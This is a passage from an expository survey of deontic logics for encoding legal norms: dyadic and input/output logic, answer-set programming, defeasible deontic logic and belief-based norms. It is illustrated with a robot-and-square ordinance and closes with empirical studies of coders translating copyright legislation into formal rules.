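| Situation | Rules broken |
|---|---|
| Outside, siren off | None |
| Outside, siren on | R2 |
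| Inside, siren on | R1 |
| Inside, siren off | R1 and R3 |

A robot in the square can't undo its breach of R1, but it can avoid also breaching R3. The table also ranks the situations exactly as far as the ordinance supports, if one situation counts as better than another when the other breaks all the same rules and at least one more. Sounding a siren outside is then worse than silence outside, but the table doesn't rank it against being inside.

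For a builder, this version has an advantage over dyadic logic because V₁ stays on the record. However, it includes no instruction to minimize violations. The constants only label what has gone wrong, so the builder has to supply the rule for choosing, much as engineers do when they train an agent with a penalty for each breach. Pigozzi and van der Torre also note that Anderson held norms to be contingent because people make them. The □ ("necessarily") therefore has to mean something like "in every situation in which this ordinance is in force", and an amendment changes which situations those are.

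### Input/output logic

In 2000, Makinson and Leendert van der Torre proposed a different approach, input/output logic, in which a norm is a pair (a, x), read as "if a is the case, x ought to be the case". A pair is not a formula, so Jørgensen's dilemma does not arise. Logic is used to derive consequences from the facts before the norms are applied, and then from the obligations the norms produce.

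Let G be a set of norms and A a set of facts. Cn(A) is everything that follows logically from A, and G(B) is the set of all x for which G contains a pair (a, x) with a in B. The four main output operations are:

- Simple-minded output: out₁(G, A) = Cn(G(Cn(A))). Draw out the consequences of the facts, collect what the matching norms require, and draw out the consequences of that.
- Basic output, out₂, adds reasoning by cases. It is the part common to all the sets Cn(G(V)), where V ranges over the complete sets of formulas that contain A. If robots need headlights in rain and also in the dark, a robot that knows only that it is raining or dark gets no instruction from out₁, but out₂ tells it to switch its headlights on.
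- Reusable output, out₃, feeds the requirements back in as if they were facts, which amounts to deontic detachment. It is the part common to all the sets Cn(G(B)), where B contains A, is closed under logical consequence and already includes G(B).
- Basic reusable output, out₄, combines reasoning by cases with reuse.

For the ordinance, G contains (⊤, ¬e), (¬e, ¬s) and (e, s), and A contains only e. Under out₁, the first and third norms apply, so the output is ¬e and s. This matches what a person would say, that the robot ought not to be inside and ought to sound its siren. Under out₃, ¬e is added to the input alongside e. The input is now contradictory and entails everything, so all three norms apply and the output contains both s and ¬s.

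Settling for out₁ would be premature. A robot still deciding whether to enter has no facts to supply, so out₁ gives it only ¬e, whereas out₃ gives it both ¬e and ¬s, which covers the siren. Once the robot has entered, even out₁ still requires ¬e, which contradicts the facts and which the robot can no longer meet.

In 2001 Makinson and van der Torre added constraints to deal with this. Their method sets aside no more norms than necessary to stop the output from conflicting with the facts. It uses the largest subsets H of G for which out(H, A) is consistent with A, where "largest" means that adding any other norm from G would bring the conflict back. Here no such H can contain (⊤, ¬e), but the other two norms can stay. Their output from e is s under any of the four operations, so the robot ought to sound its siren. Pigozzi and van der Torre also check the independence requirement and find that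 removing any one of the three norms changes the output for some set of facts. When there are several largest subsets, a builder can accept only what all of them yield or, less cautiously, whatever any of them yields.

The weakness is that the constrained output no longer contains O¬e. Logicians call it the drowning problem when an obligation drops out of the conclusions because someone has violated it. An operator who read only the constrained output would find no sign of a breach. Parent and van der Torre require any good system of this kind to keep violated obligations in its output, which they call violation detection. A builder could run the norms twice, once with out₁ and no constraints to see what the robot has violated, and once with constraints to see what it should do next. Without the words "and leave" in R3, the constrained output would give the robot no reason to go.

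### Cost and tools

Sun (2016), in *Logic and Games of Norms*, analysed how long these calculations take in input/output logic, where the task is to decide whether a formula belongs to the output of a given set of norms and facts. For out₁, out₂ and out₄ the problem is coNP-complete, as hard as deciding whether a propositional formula is a tautology. No known method avoids exponential time in the worst case, although existing solvers can solve many large problems. For out₃ Sun gives a simple loop that tests which norms apply to the facts so far, adds what they require, and repeats until nothing changes. A standard propositional solver can perform each test, and the number of tests grows only polynomially with the number of norms.

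The constraints make the problem harder because a program has to search through subsets of the norms as well as test each one. This moves the problem up to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Without constraints, out₁ and out₃ can be computed in polynomial time if every formula uses only "and".

Sun points out that modal logic in general is harder still (PSPACE-complete). This counts less against SDL and Anderson's reduction when they are applied to legal rules. Sun's own proofs use the fact that two basic modal logics are only coNP-complete when no modal operator occurs inside another, and the formulas for R1 to R3 contain no nested operators. Dyadic logic is easy to run on a small ordinance, since a program can list all the worlds and rank them. But each new atom doubles the list, so twenty atoms make more than a million worlds.

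Instead of writing a reasoner, a builder can use answer-set programming, a relative of Prolog in which a solver searches for sets of conclusions, called answer sets, that satisfy all the rules. The programmer can also write weak constraints, which an answer set may break for a penalty. Each has a weight and a level, and the solver minimises the total penalty at the highest level first. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) uses weak constraints to encode norms. In its common core, the solver guesses, for every act, whether it is obligatory, whether it is forbidden and whether the agent does it. Hard rules eliminate any answer set in which an act is both obligatory and forbidden, or in which the agent fails to do what is obligatory or does what is forbidden.

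Hatschka and colleagues list Chisholm's paradox but work through a related one, about a cottage that ought to have no fence and whose fence, if it has one, ought to be white. Their recipe carries over to the ordinance:

```
:~ -F(enter).               [1:2]   % R1
:~ -Do(enter), -F(siren).   [1:2]   % R2
:~ Do(enter), -O(siren).    [1:2]   % R3
Do(enter).                          % the fact
```

The first line gives a penalty of 1, at level 2, to any answer set in which entering is not forbidden. The minus sign means "not". Because the robot has entered, the core excludes every answer set in which entering is forbidden, so the solver can't avoid the penalty for R1. It can avoid the penalty for R3 by making the siren obligatory, and R2 doesn't apply. The best answer set therefore has the robot sounding its siren, as it should. But the prohibition on entering has drowned again, and the only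 trace of it is the penalty of 1.

The approach is attractive because mature solvers such as DLV and clasp make it fast and convenient. Hatschka and colleagues tested their encoding on a program that had learned to play Pac-Man, adding a norm against eating ghosts. Before each move, a supervisor filtered out the moves that would break the norm. Over 1,000 games, the player ate an average of 0.031 ghosts per game, against 0.043 with an earlier supervisor that used defeasible deontic logic, which has its own mechanism for duties that compensate for a breach. The average running time fell from about 10 seconds to under 7. When the norm protected only the blue ghost, the player ate that ghost less often under the new supervisor but also won fewer games, 90.6% against 94%, probably because the new supervisor puts sparing the ghost ahead of winning.

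These games barely test contrary-to-duty reasoning, since most of the norms were plain prohibitions. One variant did require Pac-Man to stop for a move after eating a ghost, and that variant ran just as fast. Hatschka and colleagues acknowledge that complex sets of norms lead to large programs, and that duties to maintain a condition, such as keeping a child dry, are cumbersome to encode.

The approaches differ most in what they leave the builder to do:

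| Approach | Siren duty once the robot is inside | What remains of R1 | What the builder must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyadic logic | O(s\|e), but no plain Os | The general obligation O¬e, but nothing given e | The ranking, and a decision on which facts are settled |
| Anderson, with one constant per rule | Silence would add a breach of R3 | A recorded violation, V₁ | A rule for minimising violations |
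| Constrained input/output logic | s is in the output | Nothing, unless a second run omits the constraints | A search over subsets of norms, using a propositional solver |
| Answer-set encoding | The siren is obligatory | A price of 1 | Weights and levels for the norms |

Labelled violations or the double run of input/output logic seem better for a robot that must both act correctly and account for its conduct, because the operator can still see that the robot should not have been there. The answer-set encoding is the easiest to use today, and a builder could add a separate record of violations to it.

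### Obligations from expected value

*From Actions to Obligations* (Cignarale, 2026) derives obligations from the value of outcomes, whereas all the methods above start from norms that somebody has laid down. Each possible world gets a number for how desirable it is. For each available action, the agent works out which worlds it would consider possible afterwards and averages their numbers, treating those worlds as equally likely. It ought to do α under the assumption φ, written O(α|φ), when φ holds after α and no alternative has a higher average. The notation resembles Hansson's, but φ here describes the result of the action, while in Hansson's it describes the circumstances in which the duty arises.

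The main example is the miners' puzzle. Ten miners are trapped together in one of two shafts, nobody knows which, and the water is rising. There are enough sandbags to block one shaft. Blocking the right one saves all ten and blocking the wrong one saves nobody, so blocking either saves five on average. The agent ought to block neither, which saves nine for certain. In a second example, Bethany, a nurse or doctor, knows that a patient is allergic to a drug, but her colleague Alice, who will choose the treatment, does not. Given what Alice knows, the drug scores 50 on average and the alternative 40, but if she knew of the allergy, the drug would score 0. The logic yields an obligation for Bethany to tell her.

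Cignarale gives a proof that the axioms are sound and complete, but one axiom does not fit the definition. It states that O(α|¬φ) holds exactly when α is possible and O(α|φ) does not hold. If α is not among the best actions, neither obligation holds, so the axiom fails. Adding the condition that α is among the best actions would fix it. Cignarale reports no implementation.

The method can handle a case in the square example that the others leave open. Suppose a robot's position sensor has failed and it can't tell whether it is inside the square. Give being outside and silent a value of 10, being inside and sounding the siren 4, and being inside and silent 0. If sounding the siren outside has a value of 8, then sounding it averages 6 and silence averages 5, so the robot ought to sound it. If sounding it outside has a value of only 5, the average for sounding it drops to 4.5 and the robot ought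 to stay silent. Both sets of values are consistent with R1 to R3. The council never said how much worse one breach is than another, so whoever picks the values decides what the robot ought to do.

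## Handling exceptions, conflicts and permissions

The robot in the previous section never had a permit. R4 lets a permit holder into the square despite R1, but R6 bars even permit holders during an emergency closure. Regulations often layer exceptions like this. The Australian code for telecommunications companies, for example, forbids closing a customer's complaint but permits it in several circumstances, including when the customer consents. *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) encodes this passage in defeasible deontic logic (DDL), a logic of rules in which a stronger rule can defeat a weaker one. Guido Governatori, Antonino Rotolo and colleagues developed DDL with legal norms in mind, and it is probably the best-developed formalism for regulatory text.

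### The parts of a theory

DDL extends defeasible logic, which has no obligations in it. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012), in *Revision of Defeasible Logic Preferences*, list five parts of a theory in the older logic:

- Facts are statements that nobody disputes in the case at hand, such as "the robot is in the square".
- A strict rule (→) has no exceptions. If a robot is at the fountain, it is in the square.
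- A defeasible rule (⇒) gives its conclusion unless there is evidence to the contrary. A robot with an officer's approval normally has a permit.
- A defeater (⤳) can block a conclusion but cannot establish one. A report that someone forged the approval may stop a program from concluding that the robot has a permit, without proving that it has none.
- The superiority relation (>) records which of two conflicting rules prevails.

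*Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) adds rules that produce obligations, written with the arrow ⇒O, and rules that produce permissions, written with ⇒P. *A Deontic Argumentation Framework* has a third arrow, ⇒C, for definitions such as R5, where the conclusion is an ordinary statement.

The ordinance then looks like this:

```
R0:                ⇒C ¬permit
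R1:                ⇒O ¬in
R2:  ¬in           ⇒O ¬siren
R3a: in, ¬permit   ⇒O siren
R3b: in, ¬permit   ⇒O leave
R4:  permit        ⇒P in
R5:  approved      ⇒C permit
R6:  closure       ⇒O ¬in

R5 > R0,  R4 > R1,  R6 > R4
```

R0 is not in the ordinance. It is a presumption that a robot has no permit, and R5 overrides it.

### The proof procedure

To prove that q is obligatory, a program goes through three steps:

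1. Find an obligation rule for q that applies, which means that all its conditions hold.
2. List every rule for the opposite, ¬q, including permission rules and defeaters.
3. Eliminate each rule on the list. Discard it if one of its conditions fails, or defeat it with a rule for q that applies and ranks above it. Only an obligation rule can defeat a permission rule or a defeater.

If any rule on the list remains, the proof fails. An opposing rule need not be defeated by the rule from step 1, so different rules for q can defeat different opposing rules.

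To prove that q is permitted, the program needs a permission rule in step 1. The list in step 2 contains only obligation rules, because permission to enter does not conflict with permission to stay out. If the superiority relation has no cycles and the facts contain no conflicting duties, DDL never makes both q and ¬q obligatory.

### Four cases

If a robot is outside the square without approval, the only fact is ¬in. R0 applies because it has no conditions, and the only rule that conflicts with it, R5, does not apply because it requires approval. The robot therefore has no permit. R1 applies, and the conflicting rule, R4, does not because it requires a permit, so the robot is obliged to stay outside (O¬in). R2 also applies, but R3a does not because it requires the robot to be inside, so the siren must be off.

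If the same robot is inside, the fact is *in*. The proofs of ¬*permit* and O¬*in* still hold. R3a and R3b now apply and R2 does not, so the robot ought to sound its siren and leave. DDL represents a violation as an obligation together with a fact that contradicts it, here O¬*in* and *in*. This avoids Chisholm's paradox, and also the drowning problem, in which a violated obligation is lost. The method works because a condition such as ¬*in* has to match a fact. A rule that should respond to the duty to stay out needs O¬*in* as a condition instead, so the person encoding the norms decides for each rule whether to allow deontic detachment.

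With an approval, the facts are *approved* and *in*. R5 and R0 both apply and conflict, and R5 ranks higher, so the robot has a permit. The proof that it may be in the square starts from R4. Two rules oppose R4, but R4 defeats R1, and R6 does not apply because there is no closure, so the permission holds. A proof of O¬in fails because R4 applies and no applicable obligation rule ranks above it.

During an emergency closure, the facts are *approved*, *in* and *closure*. The robot still has its permit and R4 still applies, but R6 also applies, and no rule for entering ranks above it, so the permission cannot be proved. The prohibition O¬in follows from R6, which also defeats R4, the only opposing rule. The robot is in breach, but neither R3a nor R3b applies to it, so the encoding preserves the gap in the council's drafting.

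### Compensation

DDL also has an operator for duties that arise from a breach. In b1 ⊗ b2, b1 is obligatory, and b2 becomes obligatory once b1 is violated. An encoder might be tempted to merge R1 and R3a into one rule:

```
⇒O ¬in ⊗ siren
```

A single rule that requires b1, or b2 if b1 is violated, is shorter than two separate rules but means something different. Governatori and colleagues hold that an agent who breaks b1 but does b2 has still complied with the single rule, though to a lower degree. If b1 and b2 come from separate rules, the agent has kept one and broken the other, so the case as a whole is not compliant. In their example, a customer must pay an invoice within seven days, or else with 5% interest, or else with 10%. A customer who pays the 10% has still complied with the contract.

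That is a fair reading of an invoice, but it is less convincing for their other example, section 29 of Australia's National Consumer Credit Protection Act 2009, which forbids credit business without a licence. They encode the ban with ⊗ and a civil penalty of 2,000 penalty units, so an unlicensed lender who pays the penalty has complied to a lower degree. But the section also provides for two years in prison, which suggests that Parliament was not offering lenders a choice. The council did not offer robots a choice either, so R1 and R3 are better written as separate rules.

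Merging the rules would also change the closure case, because the duty to sound the siren takes effect whenever O¬in holds and the robot is inside, whichever rule produced O¬in. A permit holder inside during a closure would have to sound its siren, which the ordinance does not require. The published definition treats an obligation as violated if its content is missing from the facts, so a robot parked outside would have to sound its siren unless someone records ¬in.

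### Strong and weak permission

R4 gives a strong permission, meaning one that an explicit norm grants. A robot on the street beside the square has only a weak permission to be there, meaning that no rule forbids it. In DDL, an act is weakly permitted when the proof of an obligation to refrain from it fails.

A new rule affects weak and strong permissions differently. Suppose the council bans heavy robots from both the street and the square. On the street, the ban takes effect at once and the weak permission disappears. In the square, the ban conflicts with R4. Until someone ranks the two rules, DDL can prove neither the ban nor the strong permission for a heavy robot with a permit, so that robot is only weakly permitted to enter.

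Other rules can depend on whether a permission is weak or strong. Governatori and Mullins, in *Deontic Closure and Conflict in Legal Reasoning*, imagine an Italian tax law that taxes long-term residents on their worldwide income but exempts citizens of treaty countries. Anyone exempt for another reason must declare where they do pay tax. The duty to declare depends on a weak permission not to pay, since treaty citizens have a strong one.

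An obligation does not imply a strong permission, which people encoding norms may not expect. In the product licence that Batsakis and colleagues encoded, a licensee may comment on an evaluation only if permitted to publish its results, and a licensee with a commission must publish them. The team had to add a rule permitting publication in that case. Without it, the licensee would have had to publish the results but could not have commented on them.

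The philosophers Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin argued that there is only one prescriptive kind of permission, and that "strong" and "weak" merely describe how a permission arises. Even if they are right philosophically, a program must record how each permission arose, because an amendment affects strong and weak permissions differently.

An encoder can also express a strong permission as a defeater. Replacing R4 with "permit ⤳ in" would block R1 just as well. But only a permission rule can contain a ranked list of permissions, for which Governatori and colleagues introduce a second operator, ⊙. Their example, written "actual ⊙ statutory", is a section of the US Copyright Act that lets the owner of an infringed copyright choose statutory damages instead of actual damages. By their definition, the second permission follows only if the first fails, so an owner entitled to actual damages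 gets no strong permission to choose statutory damages. Two separate permission rules would better capture the choice the Act gives owners.

### Conflicts that nobody has settled

Suppose one rule bans vehicles from a park and another requires emergency vehicles to enter it, and nobody has ranked them. Each rule blocks the other, so DDL proves neither obligation, and both entering and staying out are weakly permitted.

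Governatori and Mullins defend this outcome against two alternatives. The first is that neither act is permitted, so the driver does wrong either way. They reject this because real legal systems have principles for resolving conflicts, so we should treat the law as consistent. The second is that the question of whether an act is permitted has no answer. They reject this because another rule may depend on whether the act was permitted, and a judge who has to apply that rule cannot refuse to decide.

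Both reasons apply better to a judge than to a machine that has to act. An ambulance robot at the park gate cannot distinguish two clashing duties from no duty at all, so it may do whatever its other goals favour. Its makers would probably want it to report the clash or ask for instructions. Existing software may not help them notice the problem. Batsakis and colleagues found that SPINdle, the DDL program they used, gives no warning when its input is inconsistent.

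An unsettled conflict can also affect later conclusions. Batsakis and colleagues tested a case in which two equally reliable pieces of evidence disagree on whether a defendant was responsible. The law presumes defendants not guilty unless someone proves responsibility, and compensates those who are not guilty. By default, SPINdle uses ambiguity blocking, which treats responsibility as unproved, so the defendant is not guilty and receives compensation. SPINdle also offers ambiguity propagation, which extends the doubt about responsibility to guilt and compensation, so the program concludes nothing about either. The two programs from other traditions in the comparison also drew no conclusion. Blocking gives the right answer here, because the presumption of innocence exists for cases of doubt.

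Some duties conflict only because of circumstances. In a 1990 English case, a company had planned to use two ships for two contracts, and one ship sank. The company could not perform both contracts with the remaining ship, but the court still held it in breach of the one it dropped. Governatori and Mullins conclude that both obligations stood, with damages as compensation for breaching either. DDL gives this result because it treats two rules as opposed only when their conclusions directly contradict each other, and "perform contract 1" does not contradict "perform contract 2".

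Defeasible deontic logic (DDL) also misses conflicts that matter. Suppose campers must not light fires and park rangers must light theirs with a gas burner. A ranger who is camping has both duties, but DDL detects no conflict until whoever encodes the norms adds a rule that not lighting a fire means not lighting a gas burner. In standard deontic logic, this inference would be automatic. Governatori and Mullins prefer to make it a defeasible rule, which other rules can override. A ban on camping then covers each day by default, but a specific rule that permits camping on Tuesdays can prevail.

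### Choosing the priorities

Lawyers have long had principles for ranking conflicting norms. A norm from a higher authority prevails over one from a lower authority (lex superior), a later norm over an earlier one (lex posterior), and a more specific norm over a more general one (lex specialis). Someone encoding the norms could automate these principles or write the ranking by hand, as DDL allows.

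In the ordinance, specificity alone ranks R4 above R1, because R1 covers all robots and R4 covers only those with permits. It does not rank R6 against R4, because R4 also applies when there is no closure and R6 also applies to robots without permits, so neither rule is a special case of the other. If the same council adopted both rules on the same day, the other two principles don't rank them either. An encoder has to get the priority from the words "permit or not" in R6.

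The principles can also conflict. In an example from Governatori and colleagues, Charlie, an immigrant in Italy whose parent is Italian, applies to join the army under a 1992 statute. The army rejects him under the constitution, which is the higher law. His lawyer replies that the statute deals specifically with foreigners who enlist to gain citizenship. Both sides accept the facts and the rules, so the case depends entirely on which rule ranks higher.

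The main objection to DDL as a model of law is that someone has to choose the priorities before the logic can produce an answer. Batsakis and colleagues needed eleven rules and eight priorities to encode the product licence, which has only five articles. But each priority is a line that a lawyer can read and challenge. Governatori and colleagues treat the ranking as the part of a case that a citizen can argue about, since a citizen cannot change the law or the facts. They also prove that changing a theory's conclusions by revising only its priorities is NP-complete, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

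Some recent systems try to avoid a hand-written ranking. *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (2026) builds specificity into the meaning of its formulas. A situation does not violate a general obligation if it complies with a more specific one that overrides it. But a contrary-to-duty obligation is also more specific than the obligation whose violation triggers it. The standard example is a ban on killing combined with a rule that anyone who kills must do so gently. If specificity alone were enough to override an obligation, a gentle murder would break no rule. The more specific norm does not always prevail. Under *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (2024), a later norm about a more general kind of behaviour can defeat an obligation inferred from an earlier norm.

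A hand-written ranking is less elegant but seems safer for a real ordinance. According to *A Deontic Argumentation Framework*, known transformations can remove all priorities from a theory without changing its conclusions. Priorities therefore add no logical power and only make it convenient to keep one rule per provision.

### The cost of computing the answer

Governatori and colleagues prove that a program can compute every conclusion of a propositional DDL theory in time proportional to the theory's size, which they define as the number of rules plus the number of times a literal (an atom or its negation) occurs in them. Their algorithm deletes conditions that hold and rules whose conditions fail. When a rule has no conditions left, the algorithm compares it with opposing rules. Each deletion makes the theory smaller, so the number of deletions cannot exceed the theory's initial size.

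The result has two limits. Its measure of size leaves out the priorities, which could in principle outnumber the rules. And a rule with variables stands for all its instances, so one rule about every robot becomes a thousand rules when there are a thousand robots.

Input/output logic with priorities among norms is much harder to compute than the basic logic. The method takes the largest sets of norms that cause no conflict and keeps only the preferred ones. Set A is at least as good as set B if, for every norm found only in B, some norm found only in A ranks at least as high. The output is whatever every preferred set yields. Sun proved that deciding whether a formula belongs to this output is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, even for out₁, the simplest operation. The constrained version without priorities is just as hard, so the priorities don't cause the increase.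 Sun places the problem at the third level for a related system, the philosopher John Horty's deontic default logic.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to input/output logic, which accepts any propositional formula in a norm. DDL accepts only literals and deontic literals, so it cannot directly express a duty to "leave or switch off the engine". The difference in theoretical limits may not matter for texts of moderate length. Batsakis and colleagues encoded US reporting requirements for new drugs as 96 rules, and all three of their programs, including two with worse theoretical limits, returned answers within about 0.3 seconds.

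### Rules that depend on what the agent believes

DDL starts from facts, but a robot has only sensor readings. If its position sensor fails, neither in nor ¬in is a fact, so neither R2 nor R3 applies and the robot has no duty about its siren.

In *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026) let norms depend on beliefs ("doxastic" means "about belief"). Their example is an autonomous car with an emergency vehicle behind it and possibly a cyclist on its right. Bc means that the car believes there is a cyclist, and B̂c (short for ¬B¬c) means that it cannot rule one out. F(right|Bc) forbids moving right only if the car believes a cyclist is there, while F(right|B̂c) also forbids it when the car does not know. The content of a norm must be a single atom or another norm, which keeps the underlying deontic logic close to ordinary propositional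 logic. Unlike in DDL, an act can be both obligatory and forbidden without either norm blocking the other.

Each norm has a weight for how serious a violation is, and the car then picks the action with the lowest total weight of violations in the worst case that its beliefs allow. Suppose the duty to make way by moving right has weight 1, the ban on moving right into a cyclist has weight 2, and the car doesn't know whether a cyclist is there. The worst-case total is 2 for moving right and 1 for staying put, so the car stays put. If there was no cyclist, moving right would have violated neither norm, so the best decision given the car's beliefs can still be wrong in fact.

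Engesser and Ciabattoni prove that the two coincide if the agent knows which norms exist, the norms' conditions concern only its own beliefs, and those beliefs are true. A program can then find the best decision with a solver for weighted partial MaxSAT, the problem of satisfying all of one set of formulas and as much as possible of a second, weighted set. They have not yet implemented this method.

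They redraft the norms to meet these requirements. The car must move right if it believes an emergency vehicle is coming and can rule out a cyclist, and must not move right if it cannot rule one out. A car that is unsure about a cyclist therefore violates nothing by staying where it is. But a car with no sensor on its right side can never rule out a cyclist, so it never has to make way for an ambulance. Traffic law is unlikely to excuse this. The obvious repair is to oblige the car to find out whether a cyclist is there. The logic cannot express an obligation to hold a belief, but it could require the car to carry out a check.

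Weights also replace priorities, with more specific norms getting higher weights. Three violations of weight 1 then outweigh one of weight 2, whereas in DDL the number of opposing weaker rules makes no difference. R4 cannot have a weight because nobody can violate a permission, so the encoder would have to write the exception for permit holders into R1.

Another oddity of this method is that the weight of R1 can determine whether the robot with the failed sensor should sound its siren, even though R1 is about being in the square and the siren has no effect on whether the robot has broken it. Suppose the robot has no permit, R1 and R3 have a weight of 1 each, and R2 has a weight of 3, leaving aside the duty to leave. Sounding the siren breaks R1 if the robot is inside the square and R2 if it is outside, so the total weight of broken rules is 3 at worst. Silence breaks both R1 and R3 if the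 robot is inside, for a total of 2 at worst, so the robot should stay silent. If the council then raises the weight of R1 to 3, the worst case is 3 for sounding the siren and 4 for silence, so the robot should sound it.

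## Translating legal text into formal rules

R1 forbids a delivery robot to enter the square, but an obvious encoding, O¬in, forbids it to be in the square. Under this encoding, a robot whose permit expires while it is inside breaches R1, even though it entered with a permit. Anyone who encodes a real statute makes many choices like this, and experiments show that different coders make them differently.

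### From the text to a tested set of rules

*An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025) describes a way to encode the Australian Copyright Act by hand in defeasible deontic logic (DDL). Combined with the preparation and testing that other teams describe, the procedure has six steps:

1. Split the text. Articles in the Australian telecommunications code can run to four or five pages, so Horner and colleagues cut them into snippets. A model may miss details in a long snippet, while very short ones make it harder to reuse atoms.
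2. Fix the atoms. The copyright method offers five sentence patterns. One of them, subject–predicate–object, turns "copyright subsists in the work" into an atom that joins the three parts.
3. Mark the modalities. Section 31 gives the copyright owner an "exclusive right" to reproduce a work. It contains neither "may" nor "must", but it amounts to a permission for the owner and a prohibition for everyone else.
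4. Write "if … then" rules.
5. Set priorities between rules that conflict.
6. Test the rules on cases with a known or agreed outcome.

For someone who copies a literary work without owning the copyright, the result looks like this, slightly shortened:

```
s31:  copyright_subsists, literary_work, ¬owner   ⇒O ¬reproduce
s40:  fair_dealing, literary_work, for_research   ⇒P reproduce

s40 > s31
```

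Section 40 allows fair dealing for research or study, and the last line lets it override the prohibition in section 31.

Different sentence patterns can turn the same phrase into different atoms. "The author was a qualified person" can become Author_Was_Qualified_Person or Qualified_Person_Author, which a computer treats as unrelated. Even a spelling mistake can disable a rule. Cristani, Governatori and colleagues (2025), in *An Experimental Analysis of the Legal Coding Process*, print one coder's translation of the Italian law on homicide. The first rule makes "basic_punishment" obligatory after a killing. The second sets the prison term, but its condition reads "basic_punishement", so as printed it never applies. It also sets the term at 21 years, although the law says at least 21. Cristani and colleagues recommend using a shared glossary of synonyms and antonyms, and repeating the encoding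 and testing until few errors remain.

Testing catches slips like these, but it may not address the hard legal questions. In one test case, Mario buys arsenic and poisons his brother. The coder wrote an extra rule under which these facts amount to premeditation, and the program then concluded that Mario must go to prison for life. The test shows that the rules fit together, but the coder had already decided the question of premeditation, which lawyers would argue about at Mario's trial.

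### One provision, one set of rules

An encoding is isomorphic to its text if each provision has its own rules and each rule comes from a single provision. The DDL encoding of the ordinance is nearly isomorphic. R3 is split into two rules, but both carry its number. Only R0, the presumption that a robot has no permit, has no matching provision in the ordinance.

Isomorphism makes an encoding easier to maintain. If the council amends R4, the encoder knows which line to change. It also lets a program cite the provision behind each conclusion, and lets a lawyer check the rules against the text one at a time. Kowalski's treatment of section 40(5) of the British Nationality Act is harder to maintain, because after an amendment to the subsection someone has to find and edit every rule on deprivation of citizenship.

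Some researchers give up isomorphism on purpose. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) asked language models for decision trees that follow the steps an expert would take in a case, regardless of the order of the text. Such a tree may be easier to apply, but it is harder to update when the text changes.

Coders can share encodings between programs using LegalRuleML, a standard from the consortium OASIS. It is based on XML, which uses tags to label the parts of a text. The tags distinguish constitutive from prescriptive rules, mark obligations, permissions and prohibitions, link rules to their sources and record which rule overrides which. LegalRuleML does not prescribe a reasoning program, so each program translates the file into its own language. A file can also hold alternative encodings of the same provision, which is useful when lawyers disagree about what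 the provision means.

Cristani and colleagues nevertheless had their coders write DDL directly, because they find LegalRuleML wordier and less transparent. A common format also doesn't ensure that coders use the same atoms, so two files can follow the standard and have none in common.

### The copyright experiment

*Converting copyright legislation into machine-executable code* (Witt, Huggins and colleagues, 2021) reported early results from what seems to be the first experiment on whether coders agree, and *Encoding legislation* (Witt, Huggins and colleagues, 2024) gives the full results. Three legally trained research assistants, who had already worked together on a project of this kind, encoded parts of the Australian Copyright Act in Turnip, the DDL language.

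In the first week, each coder worked alone for up to seven and a half hours on sections 40, 41, 41A and 42, which contain exceptions for fair dealing. At the start of the second week, the coders met for two hours and agreed on the key atoms. They then worked separately on sections 31, 32 and 36, which define copyright and its infringement.

The researchers compared each pair of coders by dividing the number of atoms or rules the two shared by the average number they had written. They did this for the files as submitted and again after cleaning them, mostly by standardising the form of atom names and repairing rules that would not run. The table gives the average for the three pairs, with the lowest and highest pairwise values in brackets.

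| | Week 1, alone | Week 2, after agreeing on atoms |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms, as submitted | 4.3% (0–11.5%) | 57.6% (51.9–63.0%) |
| Atoms, cleaned | 39.6% (30.1–56.1%) | 84.9% (81.2–87.6%) |
| Rules, as submitted | 0% | 1.0% (0–3.0%) |
| Rules, cleaned | 16.9% (10.6–28.6%) | 38.7% (26.9–53.5%) |

Horner and colleagues cite this experiment but assign some of the figures to the wrong week. They report that coders working alone agreed on 0% of rules exactly and about 3% in meaning, and that after the meeting they agreed on 10–30% exactly and 26–53% in meaning. In the original, the 3% is the second week's figure before cleaning, and the 10–30% is the first week's figure after cleaning. Their contrast between exact agreement and agreement in meaning is also misleading, because the cleaning mainly concerned form.

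The error makes the meeting look more effective than it was. In the cleaned files, average rule agreement rose from about 17% to 39%, and part of that rise may be due to the change of provisions. Agreeing on atoms did little to make the submitted rules match, and they almost never did in either week.

The coders differed partly in how finely they divided the text. For section 40, one coder used a single atom for "research or study", while another wrote eight separate atoms for courses, lecturers and teachers. They also encoded exceptions differently. Section 31(1)(c) gives the owner of copyright in a literary work "other than a computer program" a right over commercial rental. One coder wrote a single rule with "not a computer program" among its conditions, while another wrote a general rule and a second rule that overrides it for computer programs.

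Witt and colleagues call both versions technically sound and the single rule simpler, but the two versions can give different answers in DDL. Suppose the facts describe a work as a poem and don't mention computer programs. The general rule applies by default, so the second version gives the owner the right. The single rule needs proof that the work is not a computer program, so it doesn't give the owner the right without a further rule.

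This supports a criticism in *ICAIL 2021*, the conference review that questioned the need for deontic operators. The reviewer objected that the experiment could not show whether the coders' programs behaved differently or were only written differently. The coders may also have interpreted the Act differently. The review proposes giving all the coders the same intended interpretation, as a set of expected results, and testing whether their rules produce those results.

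### A stricter method, and what encoding costs

The 2025 copyright study tested its method on two groups of four law students in Dhaka. After training, each group encoded sections 31, 32 and 36 while the researchers monitored them. The groups then encoded sections 40, 41, 41A, 42 and 46 on their own. The researchers measured agreement on the rules as written, then again after matching rules that differed only in wording.

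With monitoring, the groups agreed on 86.7% of rules as written and 97.3% after matching, compared with 18.1% and 37.5% without it. *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* presents these results as a large improvement on the earlier experiment, where coders working alone agreed on 0% and 16.9%.

The comparison is loose because it compares groups with individuals, and results matched by meaning with results whose form was cleaned up. Agreement fell sharply once the researchers stopped monitoring, which suggests that much of it came from their guidance, although the groups had also moved on to different provisions.

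Agreement also does not guarantee a correct encoding. Section 31 defines copyright "unless the contrary intention appears", a standard drafting phrase that allows for places where the Act uses the word in another sense. The study's own worked example turns this phrase into a rule that copyright does not subsist in a work if an "opposite intention" appears, so two groups trained on that example could agree completely on an incorrect encoding.

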